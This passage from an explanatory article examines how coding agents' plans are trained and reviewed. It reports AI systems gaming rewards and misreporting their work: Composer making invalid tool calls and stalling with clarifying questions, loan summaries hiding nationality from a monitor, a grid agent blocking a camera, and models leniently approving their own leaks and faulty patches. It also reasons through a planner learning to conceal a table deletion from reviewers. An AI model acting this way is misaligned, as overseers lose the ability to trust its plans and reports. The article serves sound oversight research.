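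| 4. Planning, criticism and execution are separate short tasks, linked only by readable records | No | Clearing the context or using a planning subagent separates planning from execution, but neither adds a critic; `opusplan` alone keeps the conversation |
| 5. Software holds execution to the approved actions, time and budget | Partly: permission modes limit kinds of action, not the steps of the plan | OpenDev also limits how many rounds an agent can run |
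| 6. Work proceeds in small steps, and an independent monitor can stop it and reopen the plan | Partly: this depends on the permission mode and on how closely the user watches | OpenDev's main agent can call the Planner again, but it decides when |

Plan mode doesn't fully pass any of the tests. The alternatives make the most difference to the fourth, because they were designed to save context, restrict tools or use a cheaper model for part of the work. OpenDev can plan again during execution, which helps when a software test fails or the job turns out to be larger than expected. It wouldn't help with the fraud report, because every software test in the shop's project could pass even if the report was broken.

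A user could combine `opusplan` with a cleared context, so that Sonnet executes Opus's plan without seeing the planning conversation. The two phases would then share little beyond the plan, the standing instructions and whatever habits the two models have in common. In the shop, Sonnet would receive a five-step plan that still ended with deleting `logins`, a step the developer would already have approved.

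## How does training on the whole task shape the plans a model writes?

Planning and execution normally share the same weights, which are set during training. A model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of it. Developers of coding agents then usually add reinforcement learning on complete tasks. The model attempts a task with working tools, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If an attempt includes a plan, the score for the finished work changes how the model plans as well as how it codes.

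### One reward for the plan and the work

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trains its own coding model. In each training task, the model receives a codebase and a request, and responds with a long series of searches, edits and commands. The reward depends on whether the code is correct and concise and follows good engineering practice. The model attempts each task several times in a copy of the harness Cursor's users have, and Cursor trains it by comparing the attempts.

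A short derivation shows how such a reward reaches a plan. Let *x* be the request, *p* the plan, *e* everything the model does to carry the plan out, *R* the final reward and θ the weights. The model writes plan *p* with probability π(p | x; θ) and then executes it in the way *e* with probability π(e | x, p; θ). Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is a sum over all possible plans and executions:

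J(θ) = Σ π(p | x; θ) · π(e | x, p; θ) · R(p, e)

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient splits into two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ( ∇ log π(p | x; θ) + ∇ log π(e | x, p; θ) ) ]

The first term changes how likely the model is to write that plan again, and the second changes how likely it is to carry the plan out the same way. The same *R* multiplies both terms, and both adjust the same θ. Training usually subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the task from *R*, so an attempt with a below-average reward makes its plan less likely.

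This formula credits a plan for what follows it, not for describing the work completely or honestly. That is often good enough, because a plan that names the right files tends to lead to better code. The summaries Composer 2 writes when an attempt outgrows its context closely resemble plans. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model writes in the attempt, including these summaries. Summaries that lose vital information become rarer because they lead to failed tasks. But only the model reads these summaries, so the reward makes them more useful to it, whether or not a person could follow them. A plan also has to inform the user, and the final reward is a poor measure of whether it does.

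Training on results can also reduce the kind of mistake that ruined the plan for the login records. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks graded by hidden tests. On tasks the model could solve only after training, it had stopped making several common errors, including dropping a requirement and relying on an unchecked assumption. But training discourages unchecked assumptions only where a test exposes their consequences. If no hidden test runs the fraud report, a plan that breaks it can still earn the full reward.

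Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and that a single reward at the end gives little indication of which decision helped or hurt. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore kept the reward over the whole attempt but added feedback at particular points. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond as it would have with the hint in view. Cursor used this for tool calls, coding style and communication. The same technique could presumably correct a plan that leaves something out, if someone knew where the gap was.

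### What developers have disclosed

Several other reports give enough detail to show what the reward covers. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team, describes training inside several harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an openly published training recipe for a language model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares ways of judging a coding agent's work.

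| Report | Main reward for coding tasks | Role of planning | Role of plan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Quality of the result, with smaller rewards for style and communication | Writing plans is one of the model's uses | None described |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Full score only if all target tests and regression tests pass, with smaller rewards for good process | Some harnesses include explicit planning | None in the reward rules |
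| *The Verification Horizon* | Tests on the final code; user replies in a separate experiment | No separate reward in the test-based training | Replies of every kind count, with no special treatment of approvals |
| *Rufus-Air* | 1 if all final tests pass, otherwise 0 | No separate reward | None in the reward |
| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Share of target checks passed; 0 if existing behaviour breaks | No separate reward | None in the reward |

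Some of this training includes planning. For the first Composer model, Cursor asked for the best response to each problem, "be it a code edit, a plan, or an informative answer", so a plan can be the finished product that is scored. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model developed a tendency during training to write a specification before any code. That would make sense if attempts with a specification scored better.

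The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the training recipe for Codex. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable recipe for the Claude models. It is therefore unknown whether a user's approval or rejection of a plan plays any part in training these models.

Adding an approval step to training would not be technically difficult. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who can approve, decline or defer a list of proposed actions. Fixed rules make the decision and a language model only puts it into words, so the agent cannot gain extra permission through persuasion. The environment also checks later actions against the recorded decision. A similar environment could require approval between planning and execution in every training task.

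### When a rejected plan earns nothing

Suppose a developer of coding models added that step, and a rejected plan ended the attempt with a reward of zero. If a plan has probability *q* of approval and the work then scores *s* on average, the plan's expected reward is *q* × *s*.

In the shop, the full plan ends with "Delete the table `logins`". That line alarms some reviewers, so the chance of approval is only 0.6. Approved work scores 0.9, which gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A second plan leaves the deletion out. Reviewers approve it with probability 0.9 and the work scores 0.8, for an expected reward of 0.72. If the model writes the two plans equally often, the average reward is 0.63. The full plan earns 0.09 less than that and the second plan earns 0.09 more, so training makes the omission more common.

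This can happen without any intention to deceive. The model may have left the line out at random the first few times, and the training algorithm then reinforced whatever preceded a higher reward.

An agent that omits the deletion from its plan may leave the table alone, in which case the reviewers' caution has worked and the fraud report survives. Or it may delete the table anyway during execution. If the scorer gives higher marks to a tidy database and nobody compares the work with the plan, the undisclosed deletion might even score 0.9, which would raise the expected reward to 0.81. A reward based on approval and final results does not by itself distinguish an honest omission from a concealed deletion.

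The example assumes that approval is part of training and that the final score doesn't reflect the full harm of whatever the plan left out. It also assumes that the model writes both kinds of plan at least occasionally, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Finally, the size of the rewards has to matter. If the scores are fixed at exactly 0.9 and 0.8, the full plan wins 60% of independent head-to-head comparisons, since it wins whenever reviewers approve it. An algorithm that learned only which of two attempts did better would then favour the full plan.

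In this example, a reviewer can remove the incentive to omit the step without catching most omissions. Suppose the reviewer discovers the missing step in a share *d* of the plans they would otherwise have approved, and rejects those. The expected reward for the omission falls to 0.72 × (1 − *d*), which drops below 0.54 once *d* exceeds 25%. If a discovered omission earns −0.5 instead of zero, the threshold is about 15%. The example doesn't show how often users would actually notice omissions.

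Requests for revision also help, because a first refusal is no longer final. The next table assumes that every new version has the same chance of approval as the first, and that extra rounds carry no penalty.

| Versions the reviewer will read | Expected reward, full plan | Expected reward, plan with omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

With three versions, the full plan scores higher than the omission, but a penalty of 0.1 for each extra round would be enough to make the omission score higher again. Composer 2's reward includes a penalty that grows with the number of turns and the amount of text.

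The rule in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* addresses the concealed omission more directly. Its simulated user gives no permission for actions missing from the request. An agent that left the deletion out of its plan would have no authority to delete the table later, so hiding the step would gain it nothing if the harness enforced the rule or the reward punished violations.

### Evidence from tests and user reactions

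The omission example is hypothetical, but developers have often seen reward hacking, in which training reinforces behaviour that raises the score without doing the job properly. *The Verification Horizon* points out that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code, so an agent that copies the original fix from the internet can score as well as one that finds the bug. In one set of training attempts, about 4% involved retrieving such a solution, and 72% of those passed the tests, against 60% overall. The Qwen team then monitored the whole record of each attempt and penalised suspicious shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used this monitoring to look for leaked solutions, but it could also be used to compare an agent's actions with its plan.

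User reactions are closer to plan approval than tests are. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains on them in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gives users a version of Composer, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

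The same training process taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was on course to edit far less, and changed the reward.

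The clarifying questions are the closest documented case to the omission example. In both, the reward changes what the model shows a user before it does any work. Composer became too hesitant, while the planner in the example becomes too reassuring, but the cause is similar. One outcome always earns zero, and the model's behaviour shifts depending on whether the alternatives earn more or less than that. If bad work earned a negative score and a rejected plan earned zero, training might favour plans that are likely to be rejected when the task is difficult.

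Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated scorer because they are trying to get something done. This is persuasive for faults that users run into quickly. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour. The shop's fraud report runs at night, so the developer might keep the edits without complaint, and Composer might be rewarded for them hours before anything fails. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, and that feedback might capture more of these delayed faults.

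The Qwen team had a more encouraging result when it trained a model on user feedback from about 125,000 conversations between an assistant and senior engineers at the company. A language model labelled 76.6% of the engineers' replies after the opening request as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The team then trained the model to favour responses that the engineers had approved of and avoid those they had criticised. It succeeded on 59.8% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the tasks it still failed, an AI judge scored its communication 26.5% higher, partly because it explained problems to the user more clearly.

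Training on user reactions can make a model more open about problems, but those reactions provide less information when the user is unaware of the problems. An engineer who never notices an omission will probably move on to the next request, which the labelling model would tend to mark as neutral. The method still trains the model to reproduce neutral responses, so the model would still sometimes make such omissions.

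### Rewarding a plan by judgement alone

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to assign credit. An overseer judges each step when the model takes it, including how useful the step looks for the rest of the job. Training reinforces the step based on that judgement and any immediate reward, but not on anything that happens later.

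Let r₁ be the reward for the plan and r₂ the reward for the execution. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses this gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ (r₁ + r₂) · ∇ log π(p | x; θ) + r₂ · ∇ log π(e | x, p; θ) ]

The plan's own reward drops out of the second term because nothing the model does during execution can change it. MONA also removes r₂ from the first term:

E[ r₁ · ∇ log π(p | x; θ) + r₂ · ∇ log π(e | x, p; θ) ]

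A plan then gets no reward for making the later work score well, unless the overseer foresaw that benefit and included it in r₁.

The most relevant of the three experiments is structured much like planning and execution. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for coverage. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass them. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on proper tests it had not seen. Training with MONA on the same scores gave a lower measured reward but better programs. The pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

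The reviewer in that experiment resembles a user who checks whether each step of a plan is right but doesn't ask what is missing. But the setting was artificial. Each task had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve in training.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. A monitor penalised any mention of it, but with ordinary training the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for acceptance, the summary sounded favourable. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model described the same finances with more doubt. With MONA, the final decisions did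 not depend on nationality.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole under a camera. When training took enough future steps into account, the agent learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, which a fully myopic agent did not do. Agents could still behave well when the approval contained some random error, provided the researchers adjusted how many future steps the training took into account.

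Plan approval already produces roughly the kind of judgement MONA needs, since the user decides before seeing any result. A developer could reward the plan based on that decision alone, without using the test results, but this would not fix the omission example. If r₁ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the full plan earns 0.6 on average and the plan with the omission earns 0.9, which is a larger lead than before.

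Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA the agent still has reason to influence whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater expect good consequences. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the rating can make this kind of hacking more likely, and a written plan is partly such an argument. MONA takes away the reward for using the plan to prepare a later trick, but the overseer still has to catch misleading plans, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge well.

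MONA also has a drawback, which is that the agent doesn't learn strategies whose value only the outcome reveals, even excellent ones. Composer 2's summaries improved because their consequences fed back into training, and strict MONA would prevent plans from improving this way. Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for special cases in which even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

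### Reasoning that the user does not see

Before presenting a plan, many models write out reasoning that the user sees only in part or not at all. Training on the visible plan can change this reasoning too. If *c* is the reasoning, the ordinary gradient gains a third term, R · ∇ log π(c | x; θ), so a reward for an approved plan also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. A developer can leave that term out, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the plan, so a habit learned in one could spread to the other. A model that learned to leave alarming steps out of its plans might also mention them less in its reasoning, which would make the reasoning less useful for checking the plan.

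The loan experiment offers only indirect support for this worry. It shows that ordinary training on a final decision can lead a model to encode information in a form that a monitor misses. It doesn't show that penalising visible text changes private reasoning, because the monitor could read everything the model wrote. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still encoded the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

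Some developers of coding models shape the model's reasoning directly. The KwaiKAT team penalises repetition in it, and Cursor includes its length when penalising long attempts. Cursor also noticed that Composer 2 had started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and says it sometimes adds rewards that correct emergent behaviour like this. None of these measurements tests whether the reasoning still mentions what the plan leaves out.

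### Separate models with the same reward

Using separate models to plan and execute would not remove the incentive to omit an alarming step. If the planner has its own weights θ₁, its gradient under a shared reward is E[ R · ∇ log π(p | x; θ₁) ], which has the same form as the planning term in a single model's gradient. The expected rewards of 0.54 and 0.72 stay the same whichever model carries out the plan.

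In robotics, *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains a planner on whether the task succeeds, while the perception and movement components stay fixed. The planner still learns to write whatever makes those components succeed.

To test how far this can go wrong, Farquhar and colleagues ran a variant of the loan experiment in which a separate, frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result was used as the approval score for the summary. The model in training quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account. The frozen copy could not learn, so this effect did not depend on training it to respond to the tone.

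Separate training can still limit what a planner and executor achieve together. In another analysis with a frozen decision maker, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training first taught the model a trick that needed little coordination between its two steps, then a better one that did need coordination. An executor that never trains with the planner has less chance to learn the second kind.

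A critic rewarded only for finding real faults in the plan, regardless of the plan's approval or the final score, would do more to change the incentive. In the shop example, the planner would do better to write the full plan if the critic exposed more than a quarter of concealed deletions.

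## Can a model judge its own plan?

The easiest way to get a plan reviewed is to ask the model that wrote it. A developer can type "Is this plan safe?" below the five steps for the login records and have an answer within a minute. But the model answers in the same conversation and with the same weights that produced the plan, and both can influence its answer. Researchers have studied these influences, mostly on finished code and short questions, and Anthropic and GitHub have built separate reviewers to reduce them.

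### Reviewing work in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more favourably when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

- Models fixed bugs in open-source projects and rated how correct the fixes were.
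- Models fixed bugs in files with planted comments that asked for unsafe code. The researchers kept the cases in which a model obeyed the comment, then asked it how risky the patch was or whether to approve it.
- Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prewritten situations, half of which involved phishing or scam emails.
- Models handled a company's email under threat of replacement, could leak confidential documents, and rated the risk of such actions.

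In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and the rating in one response.

For the bug fixes, software tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues then calculated the AUROC of the model's ratings, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was its own earlier message (the previous-turn format), and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch together (the same-turn format). The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones.

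In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted comment. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

In new conversations, telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as the judge's own earlier message, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. In the bug-fixing task, the bias was therefore strong only when the model had written the patch and the conversation presented it as the model's own. Changing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning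 budget had no consistent effect, so longer reasoning didn't reliably help either.

These results suggest that the judge's errors come more from the context than from the weights. The judge had the same weights in every format, and in a new conversation it separated its own good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly. A user can get much of that benefit by copying the work into a new session. But developers of monitoring software have a reason to stay in the old conversation, because a follow-up question costs less when the system can reuse its earlier processing of the text.

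Plan mode closely resembles the previous-turn format, since the plan is already in the conversation as the agent's own message when the user asks about it. But Khullar and colleagues tested patches and actions, not plans, and they did not study long sessions with many turns. A model might well rate its own plans too highly as well, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### Preferences that survive a new conversation

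Models also show self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output over other models' even when nothing in the context reveals the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the preference even when judges graded against written criteria, and it was especially strong on coding problems where a judge recognised its own work. Authorship labels may matter more in some settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias judges.

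*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on coding agents. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request. Each model then reviewed the whole collection. Every review began in a fresh environment that did not identify which model had written the code, and the reviewer could write and run tests.

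Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of those by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Six of the ten models were clearly more likely to accept their own wrong implementations than those by other models. The GPT models also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so part of the effect was general leniency towards familiar work. Even so, the model that made a mistake is often the one most likely to accept it.

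No model was a dependable reviewer of anyone's code. The best, Opus 5.5, accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only about 19% of pairs. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 in new conversations, possibly because the mistakes in their study were easier to see. They asked for a patch in a single attempt, so many of the errors may have been obvious. The agents in the newer study could run tests before submitting, and the wrong implementations were ones they had submitted as finished. An agent in plan mode also investigates before it presents a plan, so the mistakes left in its plans are probably more like those in the newer study.

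### How much a shared blind spot costs

The value of a second review depends on how often the reviewer misses the same problems as the planner. Suppose the planner makes a serious mistake on a job with probability p₁, and the reviewer has a blind spot for that mistake with probability p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between the two events, which is 0 if they are independent. The probability that the planner makes the mistake and the reviewer misses it is:

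P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is P(both) − p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots in the formula. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two models that accept the same false claim.

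Suppose the planner errs on 20% of jobs and the reviewer has the blind spot on 30%. If the two are independent, an error gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.458 (the correlation times the two standard deviations), or about 0.09, raising the total to about 0.15. The reviewer then misses roughly three-quarters of the planner's mistakes. It would still miss only 30% of unrelated mistakes, so testing it on those can make it look much more useful than it is.

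With these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.76. At that maximum, the reviewer misses every mistake the planner makes, so the total reaches 0.20, the same as with no reviewer.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

A reviewer model from another company has different weights, which should make its errors less correlated with the planner's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same errors. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

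*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. This weakens the expectation that better models will provide better checks on each other. A stronger reviewer makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those may coincide with the planner's.

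Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* equally correlated judges are worth is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

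Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families share fewer errors than models from the same family. They gave 15 openly available models true and false claims, and used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

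The formula helps explain why the gain is so small. The next table applies these correlations to the planner that errs on 20% of jobs.

| Reviewer | Chance of having the blind spot | Correlation with the planner | Jobs where the error gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 30% | 0 | 6.0% |
| Different family | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

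In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than choosing a reviewer from another family. A copy's errors would probably correlate more with the planner's than those of another model from the same family, so the gain from replacing a copy could be larger. All these measurements come from short questions with known answers, so the figures for plans could be quite different.

Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answer, by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite. In the shop, these could be "another program reads `logins`" and "no other program reads `logins`". If two reviewers accept both claims, they share an error, because one must be false. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It would expose nothing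 if both reviewers wrongly but consistently believed that no other program read `logins`.

### Anthropic's separate evaluator

Anthropic has described a harness that builds whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator writes the code. An evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would, grades it against set criteria and sends back a list of faults. The agents communicate through files.

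Anthropic introduced the separate evaluator because agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The evaluator was also a language model and tended to rate model output generously, so separation alone did not remove the leniency. But Anthropic found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

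This still took several rounds of adjustment. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs for judgements that differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions. In the first version, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluator and generator had the same weights but different contexts, instructions and tools. The improvement fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that context accounts for much of a model's leniency towards its own work.

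In one comparison, a harness and a single agent each built a program for making simple video games from the same request. The harness cost over 20 times as much. Its game worked, with some faults, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. This is one example, judged by the person who designed the system. It also doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the harness had a planner and far more computing time.

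Anthropic removed parts of the harness as its models improved. An earlier version cleared the context between sessions because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the new harness ran as one continuous session. At first, the generator also worked in short stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. A later build, a music production program, took about four hours and cost $124.

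The evaluator still found important gaps in that program, including audio clips that a user could not move. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and unnecessary for easier work. But the simplification also seems to have removed the check of each proposal before any code existed, which was the part of the harness closest to plan review. Faults in an audio editor can still be fixed after an evaluator finds them at the end, but in the web shop the evaluator would run after step 5 had deleted the `logins` table.

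In Anthropic's account, no agent reviews the planner's specification. Anthropic told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in one could spread through all the later work. This avoids some planning errors, but it leaves those decisions to execution, so a user who approved the specification would not have seen them.

### A reviewer from another model family

GitHub (2026) introduced Rubber Duck in April as an experimental feature of Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal. When a Claude model runs the session, a GPT model reviews its work. In May, GitHub added the reverse, with a Claude model reviewing a GPT model's work.

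Rubber Duck can review a plan before the agent starts work, and can review code and tests later. GitHub expects plan review to be its most valuable use. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the project but cannot edit files, and it sorts its findings by severity. Each review adds delay and uses another model, so Copilot usually skips review for small changes.

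GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. If Sonnet had solved 40 of 100 problems and Opus 50, the pair would have solved about 47. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

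GitHub compared the pair only with Sonnet alone and Opus alone. It reported no run in which another session of Sonnet did the reviewing, so the improvement could have come from a different model family, from a stronger reviewer, or from having the work reviewed at all. The comparison also combined reviews of plans with reviews of code and tests, so it doesn't show how much the plan reviews contributed.

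SWE-Bench Pro measures whether an agent solves a coding problem, not whether it does so safely. A reviewer could raise that score without making the agent less likely to delete data or exceed its permissions. But some of the faults Rubber Duck finds do matter for safety. In one project, it found that new code had stopped writing a database value that three other files still read. This is very similar to the problem with the fraud report, except that all three files were in the project under review.

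The main agent still controls much of the review process. It normally decides when to ask for a review and what to do with the findings, and it gives the user a summary of the criticism instead of the full text. If the agent wrongly dismisses a warning about `logins`, the summary might omit the warning too. A user can ask for a review at any time, but would be more likely to notice a disagreement if the harness showed the reviewer's own words beside the plan.

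Coding products vary widely in how often they use outside reviewers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted AI reviews of code changes that agents had submitted to shared projects. Among the changes that received an AI review, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own, while Claude Code reviewed only 0.5% of its own. A single product can use several models, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work. They also describe reviews of finished code, and a mistake in the plan takes more work to fix once the code is written.

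### Comparing a fresh session with a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a version of the comparison missing from GitHub's test. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in the original session and in new ones, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

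Song scored each review with F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Claude scored 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with the same prompt Claude received in the new session. Claude's new-session score was not statistically significantly different from either of the other two. On code alone, Claude in a new session scored higher than GPT-5.4.

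One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer than from mixing models.

This is weak evidence about a planner's own blind spots, because Claude planted the errors on purpose in separate sessions rather than making them without noticing. Song could not check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output and did not manually check the program that matched findings to errors. The results still suggest that a team that can get two reviews should probably get one from a different and capable model.

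In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 had room to improve by reviewing its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained little, perhaps because it had already checked its work more thoroughly. A second review can also do harm. In one case, a reviewer using the same model as the writer replaced correct logic with a version that failed hidden tests. A reviewer that can only comment can't make such a change itself, but the planner can still follow its bad advice.

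### What the reviewer knows

A model can check a plan well only if it has the facts that the plan depends on. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that models can improve their plans for formal planning problems by criticising them. The prompt gives the model a complete description of the possible actions and the conditions each one requires. For each action in the plan, the model checks whether the conditions hold and works out the resulting state.

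Software projects rarely come with such a list. If one did, the entry for deleting a table might require that no program still reads the table, and even the model that wrote the plan could notice that it had not checked. Without the entry, the model has to think of the condition first, and a planner and reviewer with the same blind spot can both miss it.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, outside feedback helped agents correct their work. Agents completed an average of 51% of chains of 20 requests without feedback. They completed 59% when they were told only that verification had failed and had one attempt at repair after each failed request. For the two models tested further, one round of feedback naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The feedback came from hidden tests, so it was correct even when the agent had found nothing wrong.

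Before approving the plan, the shop's developer could supply such a fact by giving a reviewer the database's query log, which lists the programs that have recently read each table. This would probably help more than changing the model family. If a reviewer from another family saw only the shop's project, it would search the same files as the planner and might well reach the same conclusion.

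## Is the user an independent judge of the plan?

Unlike a reviewer model that sees only the project, the shop's developer may know things nobody wrote down in it. A developer who has heard of the fraud report can stop the deletion of `logins` in a few seconds, but one who hasn't must judge the plan mostly from what the agent presents. Open agency calls for judges whose incentives, information and errors do not come from the planner, and a user can be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

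### Incentives, information and errors

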